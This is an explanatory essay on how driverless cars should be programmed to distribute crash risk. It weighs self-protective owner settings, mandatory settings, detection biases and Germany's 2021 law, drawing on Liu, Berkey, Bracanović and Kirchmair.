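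The ratio of passenger to pedestrian deaths isn't enough to show whether a car shifts danger from its passengers to pedestrians. Suppose the first car's crashes kill 8 passengers and 16 pedestrians over some distance. If the second car's crashes kill 3 passengers and 21 pedestrians over the same distance, it has shifted danger to pedestrians. But if they kill 2 passengers and 14 pedestrians, the ratio is still one to seven and both groups are safer than with the first car. Perhaps the ratio differs from the first car's because the second car has excellent airbags. A regulator would need to know the deaths per mile in each group, and ideally how the same car performs with a different setting.

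### A device that makes cars steer away

Pedestrians could buy protection if driverless cars were able to recognise them individually. Liu (2018), in *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles*, imagines an "immunity device", a transmitter that identifies its bearer to driverless cars and makes them steer away. The car then has to hit someone or something else. He offers the device as a thought experiment and doesn't recommend building it.

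The first devices might go to a few people whom society has strong reasons to protect. Liu suggests that a human driver might well spare a Nobel laureate and hit an ordinary member of the public, so perhaps a car could do the same. But other people would want devices too, and if everyone had one, the devices would no longer set anyone apart. Whoever issued them would then have to rank the holders, and a car would spare the higher-ranked person. Liu adds that the software could skip the comparisons and aim for the lowest-ranked person within reach.

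If a car has to hit one of two people drawn at random from the population, and it always hits the one with the lower rank, the risk is very unequal. Someone who outranks 90% of the population would be hit in 10% of such crashes, and someone who outranks only 10% would be hit in 90%. With a coin toss, each would be hit in 50%. One person dies either way, so the ranking passes the harm test but fails the fairness test about as badly as any scheme could.

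Liu thinks assigning high ranks by merit would be more palatable, but that the profit motive makes a market more likely. Companies might offer a better rank through a loyalty programme, and insurers might sell ranks to replace the income they lose when people stop driving. In a closed market only the difference between ranks has value, so one person can rise only if another falls. If two people of equal rank each pay $100 to overtake the other, they end up equal again and no safer, and the seller has gained $200.

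A public authority could assign the ranks instead, perhaps raising them for a small carbon footprint or a clean criminal record and lowering them as a punishment. The legal scholar John Danaher, discussing Liu's work in a piece for IEET, an institute for technology ethics, finds this more acceptable at first sight than a market, because punishment is supposed to burden the person who receives it. But he notes that anyone who rejects corporal punishment may also object to raising someone's risk of injury as a punishment.

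Liu compares the device with protection that people can already get. Political leaders have bodyguards, but that arguably just offsets the extra danger of public life. Rich people can hire private security. Liu thinks this has problems, but that it differs from the device because hiring a guard doesn't directly shift the danger onto anyone else, whereas a car that has to choose whom to hit can spare one person only by hitting another.

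Danaher makes a similar comparison with health insurance. A rich person who pays a higher premium may get better care, but this doesn't necessarily harm the poor, and the premium may even subsidise their treatment. Someone who buys immunity, however, is paying for the car to hit somebody else.

The contrast is less sharp for some kinds of private security. A burglar who sees an alarm on one house may try the house next door, so an alarm can move crime as well as prevent it. But the burglar still has to choose to break in elsewhere, whereas the car has no harmless option. Liu's distinction therefore still holds if it is limited to protection that harms others "directly".

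Danaher is uneasy about the device but hesitates to say the law should forbid it. A ban would still leave somebody to decide who bears the risk, but whoever decides could use a lottery or minimise harm, and neither method depends on what the people in danger have paid.

A self-protective setting works like an immunity device that its owner can use only while sitting in the car. Liu doubts that discrimination law would help people outside the car. Access to a driverless car isn't an innate characteristic like race or sex, and American courts have required proof of intent to discriminate in cases about urban design. A carmaker could truthfully say that it meant only to protect its customers.

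### What heavy vehicles show

No carmaker sells an ethics setting yet, so the best evidence comes from vehicle weight, a form of protection people have bought for decades. In a collision, the lighter vehicle changes speed more, as in Geisslinger and colleagues' harm formula. If two 1,500 kg cars meet head-on at 40 km/h each, both change speed by 40 km/h. If one is replaced with a 2,500 kg SUV, the SUV changes speed by only 30 km/h and the remaining car by 50. If the second driver also buys a 2,500 kg SUV, both vehicles change speed by 40 km/h again.

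Large vehicles protect their occupants at other people's expense, as the self-protective settings in the payoff example do, and economists have measured the effects. White (2004), in *The “Arms Race” on American Roads*, estimated that for every fatal crash that people in large vehicles avoid, at least 4.3 additional fatal crashes involving other people occur. The invented figures in the payoff example assumed a ratio of only one to two. Anderson and Auffhammer (2014), in *Pounds That Kill*, found that an extra 1,000 pounds in the striking vehicle raises the risk of death for people in the other vehicle by 40% to 50%.

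Taller vehicles are also more dangerous to pedestrians. In *The effect of front-end vehicle height on pedestrian death risk*, Tyndall (2024) found that a 10 cm increase in front-end height was associated with a 22% higher risk of death for a pedestrian hit by the vehicle.

Weight differs from an ethics setting in three ways. It matters in every collision, whereas a setting matters only when the car has a choice. Buyers may also want a heavy vehicle to carry children or tow a boat, but a self-protective setting would have no second use. And a carmaker can change software overnight, while a heavy SUV stays heavy until it is scrapped. The studies therefore show that people will buy vehicles that shift danger onto others, but not how much danger a setting would shift.

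The two kinds of protection could also reinforce each other. Suppose a self-protective car weighing 1,500 kg has to hit either a 2,500 kg SUV or a 1,000 kg small car at a closing speed of 80 km/h. Its own speed would change by 50 km/h if it hit the SUV, but by only 32 km/h if it hit the small car. It therefore steers towards the small car, whose occupants experience a 48 km/h change in speed. Buying the SUV thus protects its occupants in two ways, since it is safer in a crash and self-protective cars would steer towards lighter vehicles instead. Liu, drawing on Lin, notes that a car which protects its occupants by hitting the lightest object available would put children at particular risk.

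Regulators have sometimes acted against this kind of trade-off. Bonnefon and his co-authors give the example of bull bars, the metal grilles on the front of some vehicles, which many regulators banned because they disproportionately harmed pedestrians and people in other vehicles. An inspector can easily see a bull bar, but would have to test a car's software in many simulated crashes to find the equivalent.

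Road death rates already differ between social groups. *Trends in Socioeconomic Inequalities in Motor Vehicle Accident Deaths in the United States* (Harper, Charters and Strumpf, 2015) found that the gap in death rates between the least and most educated Americans widened between 1995 and 2010. This shows that safer cars and roads don't automatically benefit everyone equally, even when the overall death rate falls. It doesn't show that rich people's vehicles are killing poor people, because the gap has many possible causes, including older cars and more dangerous roads. Education is also only a rough stand-in for income.

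### Driving styles that owners can already choose

Some owners can already choose how assertively their car drives. In 2019 the machine-learning engineer Omoju Miller proposed a "morality" setting for driverless cars (Vanian, 2019). An owner who liked to speed and cut in front of people could pick an aggressive mode, but would be liable if their car then hit another.

Tesla offers something similar in its driver-assistance software, which steers and brakes but requires human supervision. Owners can choose between profiles that range from cautious to assertive. In 2022 the company recalled nearly 54,000 cars over a feature that let them roll slowly through some stop signs. In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration said it was seeking information from Tesla about a profile called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often. The agency stressed that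 the driver remained fully responsible for obeying traffic laws.

These profiles affect speed and lane changes in ordinary traffic and contain no stated rule about whom to protect in a crash, so they are not ethics settings in the usual sense. The owner gets a shorter journey rather than more safety, because a car that drives faster endangers the people in it too. In this respect the profiles are closer to the speed override that a reader of Practical Ethics imagined.

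Human supervision also makes it hard to separate the profile's effects from the driver's. The Tesla driver who wrote about Harari's book couldn't tell whether the car was an Altruist or an Egoist, because the driver took over whenever the situation got risky. In a driverless car nobody can take over, so the profile's effect on other people would be easier to measure and harder to blame on a driver.

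The regulator's involvement suggests that a driving-style setting can attract attention when it looks illegal. One that obeyed the speed limit and every sign, but always moved slightly away from trucks and towards cyclists, would probably attract much less.

### Safer than before, but not treated fairly

One reply is that rich people already buy extra safety. Carmakers put more safety equipment in their expensive models and sell large SUVs, and few people accuse them of wronging anybody by doing so. If that is acceptable, it's hard to see why selling a self-protective setting would not be.

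Berkey answers that selling large SUVs that protect their buyers by endangering others may not be acceptable. He thinks people overlook the problem because they assume vehicles are like most products, which can be made safer for the buyer without becoming more dangerous for anyone else. Each company can also say that if it stopped making large SUVs, its customers would buy them from a competitor. He compares road safety with medical care, which many people think should not depend on wealth. The comparison with SUVs therefore shows that selling protection in driverless cars needs the same justification as selling large SUVs, without providing that justification.

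Another reply is that everyone may gain. The psychologist Kurt Gray told Science News that accidents would still decline if all driverless cars protected their passengers, because the cars won't speed, drive drunk or text. Waymo's record gives this some support, because its reduction in crashes that injure pedestrians is far larger than any change a plausible ethics setting would make.

Suppose that everyone faced a risk of 10 in a million with human drivers. If a fifth of driverless cars had the self-protective setting, the risk would fall to 1.4 in a million for buyers and 2.4 for everyone else. But these other people would face a risk of only 2 if no car had the setting. So they could be glad that driverless cars exist and still object that somebody made them less safe than they could have been in order to give paying customers an advantage.

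That complaint has force only if the fairer arrangement is available. Berkey accepts that we should choose self-protective cars if the only alternative were to keep human drivers. Whether the fairer arrangement is available depends mainly on how many people would refuse to buy a driverless car that didn't put them first.

The example can be extended to find the break-even point. Suppose each human-driven car exposes other people to five times as much danger as a harm-minimising driverless one. If the law bans self-protection and a share x of the people who wanted it go back to driving themselves, everyone else's risk becomes

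2 + 0.2x × (10 − 2) = 2 + 1.6x

If more than a quarter of the would-be buyers of protection refused the fairer cars, people who couldn't afford protection would be safer if its sale were allowed. Below a quarter, they would be safer with a ban.

Nobody knows how many people would actually buy driverless cars, since the surveys by Bonnefon's group asked only about hypothetical purchases. Berkey expects people to buy once they understand how much safer the cars are, but CNRS News suggests that buyers might focus too much on how their own risk compares with other people's. Someone who kept driving because a driverless car favoured pedestrians could easily be putting themselves in more danger.

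Shared fleets might remove the problem by ending private ownership. *Ethical dilemma on four wheels* (Los Angeles Times, 2016) quotes the psychologist Joshua Greene, who wrote that people now love their cars as personal possessions, so the thought of their own car killing them may feel like a betrayal. If driverless cars came to feel more like subway carriages, people might prefer the system that was safest overall.

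Robotaxis have moved some way in that direction, since their passengers can't choose a setting. Berkey isn't convinced that sharing would solve the problem. Rich people might still buy their own cars, and for a while it might cost more to take driverless rides everywhere than to run an ordinary car. A fleet could also sell protection by the trip, offering self-protective rides in the same vehicles as a more expensive tier than Waymo's current subscription. The unfairness would then be unusually plain, because the extra money would only change whom the car would hit.

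### What carmakers owe the people outside

Under Berkey's principle of Fair Risk Distribution, carmakers should program driverless cars to spread the risks of the road as equally as possible among everyone whom vehicles might harm, unless there is a compelling moral reason to do otherwise. Reducing total deaths and injuries is one such reason and takes priority. A company therefore can't satisfy the principle by making its own passengers less safe without making anyone else safer.

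He doesn't expect the two aims to conflict often. Before a crash, people don't know whether they will be in the bus or in the car that meets it, so a program that minimises harm usually lowers everyone's risk by a similar amount. One exception he mentions is someone who regularly drives a particular road in only one direction, if minimising harm there tends to endanger people travelling that way.

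Equal treatment also means something different for pedestrians, because they put almost nobody in danger. Cyclists endanger others only slightly, whereas anyone who rides in a car exposes others to serious harm. Berkey thinks those who create a risk for their own benefit should bear more of it. It may therefore be wrong for a car to swerve into one pedestrian, even to protect several passengers. A post from Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center discusses a similar rule in the German guidelines, that people involved in creating mobility risks must not sacrifice those who are not involved.

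This part of Berkey's view can conflict with minimising harm. If a car must either kill three passengers or hit one pedestrian, a harm-minimising setting would hit the pedestrian, and his view might forbid that. He says he can't fully defend the position in the chapter. It would at least protect pedestrians, who have no setting to buy, without requiring them to outnumber the passengers.

One argument for giving owners of driverless cars extra protection is that they have made the roads safer for everybody. Berkey would find this persuasive if everyone could afford such a car, because people who still chose to drive themselves would be imposing an avoidable danger for their own enjoyment. But if people drive themselves because they can't afford a driverless car, giving priority to those who own one rewards the owners for having money.

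He concludes that every company has a duty not to be the first to sell cars that systematically favor their occupants. Once one company has done so, he thinks it is probably permissible for the others to follow, because most customers would switch to the company that protected them, and refusing would no longer change who bears the risk. He considers being first a very serious wrong, but doesn't expect many companies to resist.

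The permission to follow a competitor seems too generous. Some customers would stay with a company that refused, out of loyalty, habit or conviction. On the invented figures, if 100,000 owners kept harm-minimising cars instead of getting self-protective ones, there would be one fewer death among other people every five years and one more among the owners every ten, a small net saving of one life every ten years. The permission also gives each company a reason to hope that a competitor goes first. Ideally, Berkey would have the law forbid self-protective programs and require cars to minimise harm at least roughly, so that no company had a competitor to follow.

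## Whether one program for every car would be fairer

If the law required the same ethics setting in every car, makers could not set different rules about whose life counts, and nobody could buy extra protection. For these reasons, Gogoll and Müller want a mandatory setting, and Berkey wants the law to forbid self-protective programs. But a single rule can still treat people unequally. Even if it ignores wealth, it may put children or careful motorcyclists in more danger than other people, and they would face that danger on every road because every car would follow the rule.

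### How identical code creates a pattern

Human drivers each react to an emergency in their own way. One swerves towards the kerb, another freezes, and no one group of pedestrians regularly suffers as a result. Liu argues that driverless cars remove this variety. A maker can install one program in a whole fleet, so every car repeats any preference in the code. Learning systems can produce a similar result even if the cars never communicate, because systems with similar goals and constraints tend to settle on similar behaviour. Liu thinks a pattern in handwritten code may be easier to correct than a learned one.

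A choice that seems defensible in one crash can be indefensible as a policy. A driver who steers towards an elderly woman to spare a child could give reasons that many people would accept. If every car did the same, Liu points out, the result would be systematic discrimination by age and sex. Someone who examined the crashes one at a time might never notice this discrimination.

Very small differences between people are enough to create such a pattern. Suppose cars face 1,000 choices between hitting a person from group A, who has a 52% chance of dying if hit, and a person from group B, whose chance is 50%. If human drivers hit each group equally often, about 260 people from group A and 250 from group B die. A harm-minimising program hits the person from group B every time. This saves ten lives in total, but all 500 people who die are from group B.

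If only half the cars ran this program and the other half chose at random, group B would suffer 375 deaths. Different programs can therefore partly cancel each other's biases, and a mandatory setting would prevent this. A legislature could soften the effect by requiring cars to treat small differences in risk as ties and choose at random. In this example, that would restore the even split, but the ten lives would be lost.

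Discrimination law may not help the people who lose out. Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights guarantees everyone equal protection against discrimination. Liu thinks patterns like this fall outside it, because nobody intended them and a maker can defend each decision as the one that minimised harm. He may be too pessimistic about Europe, where the law also covers indirect discrimination. This happens when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. A maker could still argue that the rule was a proportionate way to save lives.

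### The motorcyclist's helmet

Liu's clearest example of such a pattern comes from Lin. A car has to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. The rider with the helmet is more likely to survive, so a harm-minimising car hits that rider. Goodall noticed the same problem in software that minimises injury costs, but it arises whenever a car counts expected deaths accurately, even if the car doesn't measure harm in money.

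Suppose a rider with a helmet has a 30% chance of dying if hit and a rider without one has a 50% chance. Half of all riders wear helmets, and the car must hit one of two riders it meets at random. If both or neither have helmets, it tosses a coin. The table gives each rider's chance of dying in such a crash, before anyone knows who the other rider will be.

| Rule | Rider with helmet | Rider without helmet | Deaths per 100 crashes |
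|---|---|---|---|
| Always toss a coin | 0.15 | 0.25 | 40 |
| Minimise expected deaths | 0.225 | 0.125 | 35 |

A helmet makes its wearer safer under the coin toss but nearly doubles the wearer's risk under the harm-minimising rule, because the car then hits whichever rider is better protected. Five fewer people die in every 100 crashes under the rule than under the coin toss, and riders without helmets get all the benefit.

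This probably wouldn't persuade many riders to leave their helmets at home, since a helmet still helps in every ordinary crash. On these figures, going without one would be safer only if choices between two riders made up more than two thirds of the dangerous situations a rider got into. But the complaint about fairness doesn't depend on anyone changing their behaviour, because careful riders as a group would bear a risk that careless riders had created for themselves.

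A mandatory setting could make cars ignore helmets, but this would cause five more deaths per 100 such crashes. Ignoring every precaution would be harder. Driving a large SUV is also a precaution, and a car that treated hitting an SUV and hitting a motorcycle as the same would kill more motorcyclists. A legislature would therefore have to decide which facts about people's vulnerability the software may use, and any choice would favour some people over others.

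### People the sensors miss

Even a rule that ignored every personal feature would work less well for people the car was worse at detecting. Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight pedestrian-detection programs on images of real streets. In results first released in 2023, the programs detected adults about 20 percentage points more often than children. They also detected people with lighter skin about 7.5 points more often than people with darker skin. The difference between men and women was only about one point.

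These were research programs working from camera images. Some commercial cars, including Waymo's, also use lidar, which measures distance with laser light and doesn't depend on skin colour or street lighting. A car also gets many chances to detect someone as it approaches, so a miss in one image need not cause a collision. We therefore can't infer from the results how much more often a robotaxi would hit a child. But they show that software can detect some groups less reliably even if its designers never programmed it to treat them differently.

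When a car must choose whom to hit, such a gap can make an equal rule unequal in practice. Suppose a car must steer either left, towards an adult, or right, towards a child. Its software misses the adult 10% of the time and the child 30% of the time, independently. If it detects both or neither, it picks a side at random, with equal odds. Otherwise it steers towards the side that looks empty. The child is then hit in 60% of these crashes and the adult in 40%.

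The car's program gives the two lives equal weight, so reading the ethics setting would not reveal the bias. A legislature that cared about fairness would have to set minimum detection rates for different groups, as well as a rule for choosing between people. It might need to test how well cars detect groups that seldom appear in street images, such as people in wheelchairs. If every maker bought the same detector, every car would be worse at detecting the same groups.

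### Should passengers and pedestrians count equally?

Equal treatment can also be unfair if people's situations differ. Bracanović's earlier paper objected to mandatory settings on grounds of autonomy and moral damage. *Self-Driving Vehicles, Autonomy and Justice* (Bracanović, 2024) adds an objection from justice, based on Aristotle's principle that equals should receive equal shares and unequals unequal ones. Paramedics and firefighters, for instance, may retire early because they have borne more of society's burdens than other workers.

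A mandatory setting that only counts lives gives passengers and pedestrians the same claim to be saved. Bracanović thinks the two groups are unequal in three ways that matter.

- Passengers get more out of driverless cars. They travel faster and can work, read or sleep on the way, and he expects them to be richer on average.
- Pedestrians face more danger. They have no protection, and 98% of the people who die in crashes involving pedestrians are the pedestrians themselves. Someone who walks across a city also spends longer in traffic than someone who rides.
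- Pedestrians remain legally and morally responsible for how they behave in traffic, whereas passengers are no longer responsible for anything their car does.

He imagines four partygoers who go to wild parties every night and ride home in a driverless car early in the morning. In an unavoidable crash, the car can save either them or three construction workers on their way to work. A car set to save the most lives would save the partygoers because there are four of them. Yet the partygoers were out for pleasure, were better protected, and had no responsibility for the car.

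The example works only if the crash would certainly kill whichever group the car didn't save. The brake-failure case used invented probabilities of death, 20% for each passenger and 70% for each pedestrian. At those rates, hitting a barrier would cause 0.8 expected deaths among the four partygoers, and hitting the workers would cause 2.1. A harm-minimising car would therefore hit the barrier unless it carried at least eleven partygoers. Measuring expected harm deals with much of the inequality in physical protection, but it ignores how often pedestrians are exposed to danger.

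Bracanović's point about responsibility is weaker than the one about benefits. If passengers had no say in how the car behaves, that could equally be a reason not to sacrifice them. The point about benefits assumes that passengers and pedestrians are different people, but a construction worker who takes a robotaxi home can be both on the same day.

Bracanović then considers a more complex setting, "MES 2.0", which would take account of people's age, health or number of dependants. It might save the three workers because more people rely on their wages. He rejects this too, because he doubts a car could ever gather and weigh so much information in time, and because it would make the state responsible for choosing victims by demographic group. He concludes that philosophers are unlikely to find an acceptable rule and that it would be better to look for technology that makes such choices unnecessary.

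He doesn't consider a simpler option, which is that the law could give people outside the car more weight than its passengers, whoever they were. The software already has to distinguish the inside of the car from the outside, so it would need no information about anyone's health or family. If all seven people in the example faced certain death, counting each pedestrian as more than one and a third passengers would be enough to save the workers. But a car that counted each pedestrian as two passengers would kill five passengers to save three pedestrians.

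His objection therefore seems to support a different mandatory setting rather than none. It also creates a problem for the policy he favours. When a car with no ethics settings can't stop in time, the people in front of it are often pedestrians, and its default manoeuvre often protects them less than a harm-minimising car would. That is hard to defend if pedestrians deserve more protection than passengers because they benefit less and face more danger.

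### Germany's ethics rules

Germany has gone further than most countries in writing rules for these choices. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the transport minister appointed, published 20 rules. Rule 7 puts human life above animals and property. Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction based on personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution.

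Rule 9 is harder to interpret on whether the number of people harmed should count. It prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". It also states that people who help create the risks of mobility must not sacrifice those who don't.

In its explanation, the commission compares programming a car to minimise casualties with compulsory vaccination. A vaccine may harm a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and everyone has an interest in the lower risk of infection. Likewise, the commission thinks a program that minimises casualties could be compatible with human dignity if it reduces every road user's risk equally.

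In the helmet example, minimising deaths fails that condition because it makes riders with helmets less safe than a coin toss would. The program that always hits members of group B fails it in the same way. The comparison with vaccination therefore can't justify every program that saves lives overall, although makers might argue that even the people who lose out are safer than they were with human drivers.

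The commission then refuses to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. Its members couldn't agree on a possible exception for cases where several people are already in imminent danger, and they recommended further study. That exception may cover a car that will hit somebody whatever it does, but probably not one that swerves towards a bystander who was previously safe.

Owners' choices are also hard to square with the commission's rules. The commission rejects any duty on passengers to give up their own lives, so protecting oneself doesn't automatically rank below protecting others. But under rule 9, a car must not sacrifice uninvolved people to save those who create the risk. In Millar's tunnel, where the car must hit either the child or the wall, these principles conflict if the child counts as uninvolved. The rules don't address owner-chosen settings, but a setting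 that always put passengers first would clearly break rule 9.

### What the German law requires

The government turned some of these rules into a bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021). Parliament passed it almost unchanged, and it took effect in July 2021. It requires every driverless vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

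1. Its design must aim to avoid and reduce harm.
2. If it can't avoid harming one of several legally protected interests, it must consider how important each is and give human life the highest priority.
3. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not give anyone's life further weight on the basis of personal characteristics.

The official explanation lists age, sex, and physical or mental constitution as examples of personal characteristics. It doesn't mention helmets, so it is unclear whether a car in Germany may aim for the motorcyclist who wears one. According to the explanation, the government kept the rule general because any list of solutions to particular dilemmas would be incomplete. The law therefore sets limits within which carmakers write their own programs.

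The legislature left out the commission's ban on offsetting victims against one another. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, notes that the Act neither forbids a car to sacrifice one person for several nor requires it to save as many people as possible. The law firm CMS's guide, *Autonomous vehicles law and regulation in Germany*, also says that the law doesn't explicitly prohibit comparing the numbers of victims.

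This means Germany doesn't have one program for every car. Suppose a car that can't stop is heading for five people and could steer towards one person instead. One maker might program it to steer away and another to stay on course, and both could argue they had obeyed the Act. Cars with conflicting programs could share a German road, as long as none of them took account of anyone's age or sex.

The Act is stricter about passengers, at least indirectly. It authorises the transport ministry to issue more detailed technical requirements (Library of Congress, 2021), and the ministry did so in a decree the following year. Under one provision, a car that can protect its occupants only by endangering other people's lives must not treat those people's protection as less important than the occupants'. Kirchmair calls this the "Mercedes rule" because it responds to Christoph von Hugo's remark about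 saving the people in the car.

The Mercedes rule forbids the egoist position on an ethical knob and the Egoist model that Harari imagined. It doesn't forbid the reverse, so it seems to allow an owner to choose a car that gives people outside it extra protection. In practice, owners have little freedom to alter the software. The decree, as published on the traffic-law site Verkehrslexikon, forbids them to activate automated driving functions later without official approval. The bill's drafters also assumed that private citizens wouldn't own such vehicles in the foreseeable future, so they had little reason to consider what a private owner might choose.

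The bill makes keepers of driverless vehicles record data during crashes, near-crashes and unplanned swerves. The records include position, speed, acceleration, weather and software version, which would help investigators work out what a car did. They don't include the age or other characteristics of the people nearby. To find the kind of pattern that worries Liu, officials would have to combine these data with police or hospital records, and they would still know little about people who were nearly hit.

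### The European Union and Britain

An expert group that advised the European Commission in 2020 thought it might be impossible to regulate exactly what a car does when it can't avoid a crash. It would accept the car's behaviour in such a crash if this followed from how the car continuously distributes risk in ordinary traffic, and if that distribution made roads safer and treated different categories of road user more equally.

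The group's advice suits the kind of planner that Geisslinger and colleagues built, because it concerns the weights that determine how much room a car gives cyclists in everyday driving. The group also wanted driverless cars to reduce the extra danger that pedestrians and cyclists already face. That answers part of Bracanović's complaint, since a car can slow down near pedestrians long before anyone has to choose between them and the passengers.

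This standard gives makers no reason to sort people by age or sex. It allows them to reduce the number of injuries, as long as the harm doesn't fall on only a few categories of road user. A setting that puts the owner's safety first would be hard to reconcile with it. But the group's advice wasn't law, and it left open how many extra injuries a given gain in equality would justify.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves more to ministers. The transport secretary must prepare a statement of safety principles after consulting interested groups. The principles must aim to make British roads safer than they would be without authorised vehicles, and to make those vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a tougher standard than matching the average driver.

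The Act doesn't mention choosing between victims by personal features, minimising the number of people injured or letting owners pick a setting. A program that minimises harm could meet the Act's two aims, but so could an unequal one like the nine-to-one company's. Whether Britain would allow such a program depends on what the safety principles and equality law add to the Act.

### Who should decide?

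Kirchmair argues that the law must settle how cars choose between lives. Neither companies nor private individuals may make life-and-death decisions about others, except in emergencies such as when their own lives are at stake. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights also obliges states to take reasonable steps to protect life. Kirchmair thinks this gives lawmakers a reason to take minimising harm seriously, perhaps even when it means sacrificing a smaller number of people. On this view, the gap in the German Act leaves the decision to manufacturers, who have no right to make it.

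Existing criminal law can't by itself settle how driverless cars should be programmed. In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who couldn't stop and could only choose whom to hit. He said a court certainly shouldn't punish the driver for steering towards one person when others would have died if the car had gone straight on. But a court can excuse a choice without recommending it to others, and Kirchmair points out that excusing one person afterwards is different from deciding beforehand what thousands of cars should do.

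Experts can help with that decision, but Germany's ethics commission shows their limits. Its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers and a Catholic bishop. They agreed on how cars should treat personal features but not on how they should treat the number of people at risk, which matters most in many crash choices. The members also included executives from Daimler and Volkswagen and the president of Germany's largest automobile club, but nobody on the published list represented an association of pedestrians or cyclists.

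Liu thinks pedestrians and others outside the car need a say because makers and passengers have a stake in the outcome. The bystander at the lever in the original trolley problem is in no danger, but a passenger or carmaker who chooses the program stands to gain from choosing one way. Liu wants society to debate first whether cars should try to optimise crashes at all, and then how to choose and monitor the program. He compares this with asking the workers on the track what the bystander ought to do.

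Asking the public directly also has problems. Kirchmair accepts that surveys show a strong preference for saving more people, and thinks ignoring this would be a mistake. But a survey that varies only the number of people can miss whatever makes Switch seem acceptable and Bridge seem wrong. A referendum could also let people who mostly ride in cars outvote people who mostly walk.

Political compromise may be more promising. The philosophers Javier Rodríguez-Alcázar, Lilian Bermejo-Luque and Alberto Molina-Pérez question whether driverless cars face moral dilemmas at all, and they argue for moving the debate from ethics to political philosophy. Bracanović finds their case for this move persuasive, but he doubts that either field will produce a rule everyone can accept.

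Political decisions don't usually need a rule that everyone accepts. Legislatures set speed limits although people disagree about how much time a life is worth, and they can change a limit if too many people die. The German Act was made in a similar way. It includes the ban on personal features, which the commission had supported, and leaves out the question of numbers, on which the commission was divided. The bill also provided for a review of the new rules after the end of 2023, so a later parliament could fill the gap.

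A compromise of this kind is only as fair as the bargaining behind it. Carmakers can send lawyers and engineers to a consultation, and passengers who fear for their own safety can vote. The detection programs that Xinyue Li and colleagues tested missed children more often than they missed adults, but children can't vote, so somebody else would have to argue for a detection standard on their behalf.
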